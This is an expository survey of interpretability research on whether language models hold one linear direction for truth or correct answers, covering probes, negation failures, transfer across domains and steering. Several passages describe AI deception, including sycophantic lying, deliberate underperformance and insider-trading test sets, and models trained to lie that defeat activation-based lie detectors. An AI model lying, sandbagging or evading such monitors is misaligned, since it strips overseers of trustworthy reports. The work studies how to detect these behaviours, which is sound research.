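# Do language models have one internal direction for correct or good answers?

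## What a direction is and what would make one general

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes many thousands of internal numbers as it processes its input and produces its output, and researchers who have the model's files can inspect all of them. A simple classifier can often use these numbers to tell a true statement from a false one, or a right answer by the model from a wrong one. Similar classifiers identify attempts that are going well and responses that people would rate highly.

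Nobody has settled whether these readings come from one general feature inside the model or from several that overlap. The answer matters for supervising AI systems. If there is one general feature, an overseer could fit a detector on easy questions, whose answers people can check, and then use it on questions whose answers nobody can check. If there are several features, the same detector might work perfectly on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones without warning.

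### Reading and changing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

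*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information passes between layers. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. All information passed between layers goes through the stream, which makes it the natural place to measure.

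The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors in activation space. The score of an activation h along a direction w is the projection w·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. (Strictly, this is the projection only when w has length one, but a different length only rescales the scores.) The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and has known counterexamples for others.

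There are two common ways to find a direction. One is to train a linear probe, a classifier that takes only the activation as input and learns the w that best separates labelled examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the general method, which is to train any classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. The other way, which needs no training, is to compute the difference of means by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

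Most papers measure how well a direction separates positive cases from negative ones using the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the direction still separates the two groups but consistently ranks them backwards.

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, u·v divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two probes measure different things, because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and the probes may differ greatly along the others with little effect on their scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than 100 effective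 dimensions in an 8,192-dimensional space. In that paper, plain cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another (R² = 0.56). A version that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it explained 98%.

The methods so far only read the model. Researchers can also change its behavior by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction while the model runs. This replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For a v of length one, h becomes h − (v·h)v, and its score along v is zero. Steering too strongly breaks the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes one setting in which 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, which the automatic checker still scored as answers.

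### Four things that go by the name of correctness

Papers in this area use "correct", "truthful" and "good" loosely. Poulis and colleagues, for example, use "truthfulness" and "correctness" interchangeably for the statements they feed to the model, and treat the correctness of the model's own output as a separate line of research. It helps to sort the signals by what is being labeled and how that label is decided.

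| Signal | What receives the label | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A statement the model reads | The facts |
| Answer correctness | The model's own answer to a question | An answer key |
| Expected success | An attempt still in progress | The chance that it will reach its goal |
| Quality | A response | The standard of a judge or a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score responses) |

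On most test sets these labels agree, since true statements tend to be right answers and right answers tend to get good marks, but they can differ. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies that Sydney is a city in Australia. The statement is true, but it is the wrong answer to the question, and any competent judge would mark it down. A probe for truth should score the reply high and a probe for answer correctness should score it low, so a single direction cannot serve as both here.

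Expected success can also differ from the other properties. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) defines it as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. The paper derives its direction from a guessing game in which the model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The direction is the mean activation after the rewritten paragraph meets the rule minus the mean activation before. Success in this game doesn't depend on factual accuracy. A model using a plausible but mistaken method on a maths problem may also have a high internal estimate of success until it reaches a wrong answer.

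Quality depends on who judges it. A rater who can't check an answer can give a fluent falsehood the highest score. Researchers began looking for a truth direction because of this gap between what people reward and what is true.

### How the idea arose

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that does not rely on human raters. If a model's activations already distinguish true from false statements, a search procedure might find the distinction without labels showing which statements are true. That would matter most on questions that people cannot label.

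Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on logic. Take a yes-no question such as whether cats are mammals and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Record the activation for each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do likewise for "No", so that the word itself no longer distinguishes the two groups. Then train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, so as to minimise

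[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term prevents that by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. The training uses no labels.

The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (with their outputs adjusted for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth that had trained on most of the test datasets. The probes also worked on tasks they weren't trained on. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the other tasks, and Burns and colleagues suggested that models may have a task-agnostic representation of truth. They also tried to mislead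 the models with a preamble of wrongly answered questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same. They noted that a preamble with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may reflect unusual input more than imitation of errors.

Within a year, Roger (2023) objected in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He reran the experiments and found that probes with random, untrained directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The scoring method helps random probes because it allows all of a probe's answers to be flipped if fewer than half are right. One of the original researchers replied that improving from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five. That is fair, but 50% was clearly the wrong baseline.

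Roger also found at least 20 directions, all at right angles to one another, that did almost as well as the original. This doesn't show that the model has 20 separate truth features, because directions at right angles can rely on the same feature. For example, if true and false statements differ only along the first axis of a plane, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both separate them because each has a component along that axis. Removing the first axis makes both fail. Something like this happened in the experiment: ablating the direction that CCS found lowered accuracy on UnifiedQA by about one percentage point, while ablating the difference of means reduced every new probe to chance.

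Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found a deeper problem with the loss function. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-no property of the question, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not whether a linear probe could express them or whether training would find them.

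To check, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt and trained the probes as before on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and a substantial share of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic experiment, the prompt mentioned what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of each prompt, but, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out, nothing guarantees that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

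### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

Labels would have prevented the banana result, since a randomly placed word doesn't help a supervised probe predict them, but they don't solve the general problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that any usable dataset of labelled statements has to consist of settled, uncontroversial claims. For such claims, being true coincides with being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe for any of these properties would get the same high accuracy. In their earlier tests, a probe that scored above 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included sentences with "not".

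Some of the accuracy may also come from the classifier itself rather than the model. A flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labelling, so John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control, described in *Excess Separability* (2026), is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how far the real result exceeds that. Even when a property is clearly present in the model, the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in synthetic experiments that probes could recover properties well above chance even though they were pure noise for the model's task.

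### Three tests of generality

The claim that a model has one general direction for correctness can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before. These meanings resemble two of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for calling a representation a belief. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, and use requires the representation to guide the model's output.

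1. Separation: some single direction sorts good cases from bad in every domain tested.
2. Transfer: a direction fitted in one domain sorts the cases in the others, with no refitting.
3. Use: the model relies on that same direction to produce its behaviour in all of the domains.

Separation is the easiest test to pass because the search for a direction can use data from every domain at once. Suppose truth shifts activations along a direction a in statements about cities and along an unrelated direction b in arithmetic. The sum a + b will separate true from false in both domains, as long as activations vary little along a in arithmetic and along b in statements about cities. But the model has no general truth feature in this case, only two local ones that the training procedure has combined.

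A transfer test would reveal this, because a probe trained only on cities would find a and do no better than chance on arithmetic. But a failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction. The model might have one, g, as well as the local direction a, and a probe trained on cities will use both. If a varies in arithmetic for reasons unrelated to truth, that variation can outweigh g in the probe's output. Successful transfer doesn't prove that there is a shared direction for truth either, because two domains may share a confound, such as false statements that sound odd.

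Ying and colleagues found a case of separation without transfer. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth worked on one another's domains but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on cases where the model had dropped its own answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so a common direction does exist, but this result does not show whether it is a real shared feature or a sum of local ones.

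Steering experiments on a smaller Llama model give weak evidence that the general direction is mostly a composite, useful for monitoring but not part of the mechanism that produces answers. Steering along domain-specific directions widened the gap in log-probability between the right answer to a factual question and a wrong answer of the same type by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test covered only factual recall, where a direction that also carries information about flattery might well interfere.

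Other work also shows that a direction can predict an outcome without giving control over it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* studies how models choose between conflicting instructions. The direction with the cleanest separation steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition, but the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, did control the outcome. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that on medical questions, a probe's confidence about a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

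A successful steering experiment also does not settle whether the model normally uses the direction. Barez and colleagues warn that adding a vector can disturb several features at once, or produce the wanted behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. Ablation, which removes the direction, helps by testing whether the behaviour depends on it. The two methods can give different results. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably switched the language a model wrote in, but removing it did not erase the model's choice of language, which suggests that the information was also stored elsewhere. To pass the test of use, a correctness direction would have to shift behaviour when added and impair that behaviour when removed, in every domain where researchers claim it operates.

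## Do truth probes carry over from one kind of statement to another?

Truth probes often carry over from one kind of statement to another. A probe fitted on statements about cities usually works on statements about animals or chemical elements. But it may fail, or even score false statements above true ones, when the sentence contains the word "not", when checking the sentence takes several steps, or when the model is giving a user the answer they want. Neither a success nor a failure is safe evidence about whether a general truth direction exists, though researchers have tended to treat both that way.

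### The dispute over negation

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The networks did well on topics they had not seen in training, which suggested the model represents truth in much the same way across topics.

The failure on "not" mentioned earlier comes from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which rebuilt these probes on a different model, LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, accuracy fell from above 80% to between 37% and 41% when the statements were negated, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training further probes on the affirmative version of every test statement, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53%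 to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replied later that year with more optimistic results, based on very simple statements and the LLaMA-2 models. They first looked for where a model stores its judgment of whether a statement is true. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt ending in a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a prompt ending in a true one (Toronto is in Canada). The replacements that pushed the model towards answering "TRUE" were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the position of the answer itself. Most later papers also probe at the end of the statement.

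At that position, true and false statements separated clearly, and probes carried over between very different subjects. In the 13B and 70B models, probes fitted only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether such probes merely measure how probable the text is, by fitting other probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual text. The probability probes did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements are often false, such as negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

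The directions did not always line up, though. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two were roughly at right angles by layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Model size had a similar effect. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe picks up both truth and a second feature, which might be how closely words are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. Closely associated words make a true statement in "Beijing is in China" but a false one in "Beijing is not in China". Training on statements together with their opposites should cancel the association, and it did improve transfer.

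Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses these directions. The model read two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, and had to label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones (or the reverse). A difference-of-means direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic regression probe (the standard trained linear classifier) fitted on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

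This is some of the best evidence that a truth direction from one domain affects behaviour in another. One weakness, which Marks and Tegmark point out, is that the direction for likely text, a poor truth classifier, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these Spanish sentences, so this test can't easily separate their effects.

### Why a failed transfer leaves the question open

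As explained earlier, a probe can miss a shared direction when there is a strong signal specific to its training domain. A small calculation shows how badly such a probe can do in a new domain. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The average true statement differs from the average false one by (1, 2) in domain A and by (1, −2) in domain B. Individual statements vary around these averages with normally distributed noise of variance one in each coordinate.

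For a direction w and a gap g, the average scores of true and false statements differ by w·g, and the noise in the scores has standard deviation |w|, the length of w. It follows that

AUROC = Φ( w·g / (√2 |w|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best direction for domain A is its own gap, (1, 2). In A this gives w·g = 5 and an AUROC of 0.94. In B the same direction gives w·g = 1 − 4 = −3, and the AUROC is 0.17.

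| Direction | AUROC in A | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), fitted on A | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| (1, −2), fitted on B | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| (1, 0), fitted on both | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Truth raises the first coordinate by the same amount in A and B. It has a stronger effect on the second coordinate, but in opposite directions in the two domains, and each domain's probe puts most of its weight there. The probe from A therefore ranks statements in B backwards, and someone who had only that probe might wrongly conclude that the domains have nothing in common. Pooling the data cancels the second coordinate and leaves the shared direction (1, 0), which does worse in each domain than that domain's own probe.

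Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found nearly this structure in real models. They described the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative but lower if they are negated. Both come from an ordinary least-squares fit.

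The formula explains the earlier failures. In affirmative statements, the gap between true and false is proportional to t_G + t_P, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points in that direction. In negated statements, the gap is proportional to t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates true from false negated statements therefore depends on the dot product of the two gaps, which is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks negated statements backwards, as many of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. If the lengths are equal, it does no better than chance, and if t_G is longer, it transfers.

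To see whether two directions were enough, Bürger and colleagues removed differences between topics, averaged out variation unrelated to truth, and counted the main directions in what remained. They found one dominant direction for affirmative statements alone and two when they included negated statements. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third. A classifier built on t_G was 94% accurate on topics left out of training, about the same as logistic regression. Its accuracy fell to 75% on "and" and "or" statements, which were also absent from training, compared with 70% for logistic regression.

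In role-play scenes, such as one where an estate agent hides a termite problem, the classifier separated the model's own lies from its honest replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The result is promising but comes from a small sample of 104 replies, which one author had sorted by hand.

After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true and false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics. So each topic seems to have some truth-related signal of its own.

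Later replications on small models show the same reversal. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction on affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B and got an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. Vicidomini also tested a single axis, taken from the main direction of the differences between paired true and false statements. It scored 0.792 on one set of facts and 0.638 on a mixture with a second set, while a full logistic probe fell only from 0.854 to 0.841. A logistic probe also scores statements along a single direction, so one direction can serve the mixture fairly well, but the main direction of the paired differences is a poor way to find it. Vicidomini instead interprets the growing gap between the two methods as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions in mixed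 material.

### Which layer and which model

Bürger and colleagues worked at one layer, and their two-dimensional picture depends on which layer is used. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used in a closely related model, each accounted for about a third. By the middle of the network, the general direction dominated.

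Transfer changed across layers in the same way. A probe fitted on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. Anyone who chose a layer only by accuracy on the training topic could easily have picked one where the probe fails on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, which fits the rotation Marks and Tegmark saw in an older model.

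Models also differ in how well truth probes carry over. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
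| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found was due more to the model than to the probes. The trend is plausible and agrees with what Marks and Tegmark saw across model sizes. However, an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success by Bao and colleagues' standard, and they probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from how far each model's processing has got by the chosen layer.

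When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, AUROCs dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't creating the separation by themselves. Probes trained on plain statements also worked on questions paired with answers, including multiple-choice exam questions, where they generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. It made little difference whether the worked examples earlier in the prompt had right or wrong answers, which suggests that the probes respond to the final question and answer. Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's own answers to trivia questions. It kept 80% of them and raised accuracy modestly, from 55% to 64%.

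### A spectrum of truth directions

Negation is a fairly small change to a sentence. Ying and colleagues tested much larger ones in February 2026. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
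- ethical (judgements of whether an action was wrong)

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. A case counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the matching honest case, the user preferred the answer the model had already given. Sycophantic lies were uncommon, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switching 8.5% of the time.

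The other kind is called expectation-inverted lying. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The model then does what the user asked when it says something false, so a true statement breaks the agreement and counts as the lie. This separates literal truth from honesty towards the user, which nearly always coincide in other datasets. Three existing tests of deception completed the set: insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

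Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the same domain they were trained on. Probes trained on one ordinary type of statement also worked on the others, but were close to chance on sycophantic lying. They also failed on expectation-inverted lying, though they worked on some of the existing deception tests. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary types, well below chance. This makes some sense, since true statements are labeled as lies in its training data.

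Joint training fixed these failures, as it did in the two-domain example, but here it lowered accuracy only slightly. Liu, Chen and colleagues had already argued in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) that a universal boundary between true and false may exist. Ying and colleagues report that, in that work, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new ones, and that training on more than 40 datasets largely solved the problem.

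A probe trained on several kinds of statement may work on all of them only because training has added together several directions that each work for one kind. A harder test is to try the probe on a kind of falsehood it wasn't trained on, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may still miss new types of deception.

#### Comparing the probes

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with the weighted cosine similarity mentioned earlier. For probes w_A and w_B it is

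cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. If Σ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine.

The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, whether or not they transferred. It could not distinguish a pair that transferred well, definitional and empirical truth (AUROC 0.99), from one that transferred poorly, sycophancy and definitional truth (AUROC 0.60). It is therefore a poor basis for earlier claims that truth directions for different tasks are unrelated because they are nearly at right angles.

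The weighted version explains 98% of the variation in transfer. The quantity w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. This makes the result a little less remarkable, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of the test domain's own probe will rank the cases in much the same way. The measure also needs a probe already fitted in the test domain, so an overseer cannot use it to predict whether a probe will work where nobody has labels.

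#### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues then looked for directions that work across many domains and others that work in only a few. They fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had five directions at right angles to one another. Each of the five worked in every domain, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, then fitted probes on single domains using what was left. These last probes were accurate on their own domain and near chance on almost all the others.

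Ying and colleagues also erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained probes on the others. The new probes still performed perfectly on their own types, but which other types they transferred to depended on what had been erased. A calculation fitted to all these results gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six types. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that a model has some directions that work for every type of truth, some that work for only one, and many in between.

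Both extremes are well supported, though I have one reservation about the narrow one. A language model wrote most of the statements, including the false ones. If its false logical statements share some quirk of wording, a probe that detects the quirk would look exactly like a direction for logical truth alone. Ying and colleagues list this risk among their limitations, and also note that they used only linear probes and that their datasets do not cover every kind of truth.

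#### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to move the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of falsehood. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and in the Qwen models the effect appeared only when they constrained the probes more strongly during fitting.

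The sycophancy cases also differ from the ordinary ones in form. In them, the model answers a science question by naming a lettered option, whereas the ordinary probes were trained on plain statements of basic facts. Some of the failure may come from the format or the difficulty of the questions. This might explain why even base models stay below 0.75, but it can't easily explain the drop from base to chat models.

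#### What steering adds

In Ying and colleagues' steering experiment on 1,024 factual questions, domain-specific directions helped slightly and the general one hurt. The average gain from domain-specific directions was 0.05 in log-probability, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 1.05. The gain was about 0.10 where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and almost zero where it favoured the wrong one, so steering reinforced knowledge the model was already using but did not correct its mistakes.

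The useful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues proposed both earlier explanations, that sycophancy interferes and that the general direction is only a composite. The first has some support, because the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm in this test.

These results are consistent with the much larger effects that Marks and Tegmark found. In their test, the model had to label a statement as true or false, so a direction that encodes a judgment of whether the statement is true should affect the label. Recalling who wrote a book may not involve any such judgment.

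### Statements that take work to check

Nearly all the statements so far require the model to recall one or two facts. Poulis and colleagues varied how much work the statements require while keeping the subject matter the same. Their easiest statements place a city in a country. Harder ones include "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A parallel set uses equations with one, two or three operations.

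Probes could first read truth in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. A probe fitted on simple facts transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but poorly to counting. Training on a harder task did not solve this. A probe fitted on lists of two cities, where the model can just check each city, began to fail at lists of three and scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted directly on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe had missed.

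Probes carried over less well in arithmetic. Those trained on equations with one operation lost much of their accuracy on equations with two operations and more on equations with three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

Transfer also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. Yet some probes transferred better. The AUROC of a probe for one-operation arithmetic, applied to simple facts, rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe went from weak transfer to 0.96. Asking whether a statement is correct may lead the model to represent truth more uniformly across these tasks, but transfer to the hardest ones remained poor.

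This result is weaker evidence against a general truth direction if the models could not do the tasks. Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which may be unable to work out three operations while reading an equation. In that case, there would be no judgment of truth for a probe to detect. They also did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. The harder statements are longer too, which could itself affect the results. The counting result is stronger than the arithmetic one because the probe fitted on lists of five shows that the information was present. It is also more worrying for an overseer, who would want to train a probe on easy cases and rely on it for hard ones.

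### Why training would produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, and much text is false, so it is not obvious why they would keep track of truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that doing so improves prediction because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat, so a model can predict the second statement better if it has identified the first as false.

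They looked for this pattern in a collection of news articles. Annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events in the articles as certainly false, and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is rather indirect, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. The pattern may therefore reflect clusters of denials more than clusters of false claims.

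To show that such clustering is enough, they trained small transformers on artificial sequences of the form x y x′ y′. Each x is a subject, such as a country, and each y an attribute, such as its capital. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that knows which case it is in can predict y′ better. With many possible attributes, its average gain is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

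The gain is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are true (ρ = 0.99), as in most of the experiments.

Even at this value, the models learned to separate true from false in two stages. They first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 training batches. The linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at about the same time as the models became less confident in the correct y′ after a false first pair. The signal still emerged when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were.

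Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified one-layer version. After the model has read x and y, its residual stream contains the sum

−α₁ e_x + α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) + β₁ u_g(x) − β₂ u_y.

The e vectors stand for subjects and the u vectors for predicted attributes. The function g gives the correct attribute of a subject, and g⁻¹ gives the subject an attribute belongs to. All four coefficients are positive. If y is the correct attribute of x, the two e terms refer to the same subject and the two u terms to the same attribute, so each pair largely cancels. If y is wrong, nothing cancels and the sum is longer.

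The model then applies normalisation, a standard step that rescales every activation to the same length. When the sum is short, everything else in the stream makes up a larger share of the rescaled activation. This includes the prediction of the next attribute, which becomes more confident. Normalisation also makes true and false cases linearly separable, which they otherwise are not in this model. So a truth direction can arise as a by-product of comparing the model's prediction with the actual text.

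Some of this carries over to a real model. Llama-3-8B gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding a multiple of the true-minus-false difference to its activations tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences.

The account explains why a truth direction might exist better than it explains how general that direction should be. Sharing one signal across subjects can help a model predict text, because a falsehood about the moon landing makes one about the shape of the earth more likely. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, and left transfer between relations to future work. They also say their mechanism is probably one of several. In their artificial data, the "true" attribute is just the one that occurs most often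 with its subject.

If a truth signal helps a model predict what a speaker will say next, it may become unreliable when the speaker believes false things. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the task was to separate right from wrong answers by the same character.

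More capable models still have this problem. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the model to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models, which fits what Bao and colleagues found for negation. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and their written reasoning confirmed that they did so. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models.

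## Predicting whether the model's own answer is right, across tasks

Truth probes score a statement regardless of who wrote it. An overseer would often rather know whether the model's own answer is correct, and researchers have fitted directions for that too. A direction fitted on one test of factual recall works fairly well on others, but mostly fails on other kinds of task, such as multi-step maths problems. Signals available without looking inside the model, such as how hard a question looks or how probable the model's own words were, often predict mistakes about as well.

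### Building the probes

Researchers first have a model answer a large set of questions. They mark each answer right or wrong using an answer key, another language model or, for computer code, a set of tests. Then they record an activation for each question and fit a direction that separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The labels depend on the model as well as on the facts, so a question about a minor painter's year of birth may be labeled "right" for a large model and "wrong" for a small one.

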